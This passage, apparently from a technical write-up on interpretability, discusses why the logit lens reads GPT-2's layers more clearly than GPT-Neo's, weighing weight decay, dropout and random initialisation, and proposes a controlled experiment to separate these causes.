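### The explanations still open

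Models with the same residual architecture differ greatly in how readable their layers are, and a new training objective can make GPT-2's layers more readable, so readability must depend heavily on training. The skip connection lets a model keep one encoding at every depth, but the model may still store a large constant, continue to represent the current word, or convert to the output encoding only in the last block.

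nostalgebraist's suggestion about weight decay remains untested for GPT-2. Jiang and colleagues rely on a related idea when they prove that states become steadily more similar to the last one with depth. Their proof assumes that weight decay has made the network move its states along the shortest path. That is an assumption about trained networks, and GPT-2's own weight decay setting isn't known.

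Dropout's effect hasn't been isolated either, because the models that differ in dropout also differ in their data and other details, such as GPT-Neo's use of limited-range attention in every other layer. Chance may also matter. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's perplexity varied more between separately trained Pythia models than the tuned lens's did, although those models also differed in size.

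A controlled experiment would train copies of GPT-2 small on the same text, changing only dropout, weight decay or the shared table, with several random starts for each setting. It would compare the plain lens with a constant shift and with a fitted matrix at every layer. If removing dropout produced a large constant or made the lens depend on the last block, that would explain GPT-Neo's failure and at least part of GPT-2's relative clarity. If copies with identical settings differed as much as GPT-2 and GPT-Neo do, random starts alone could explain most of the difference between those two models.
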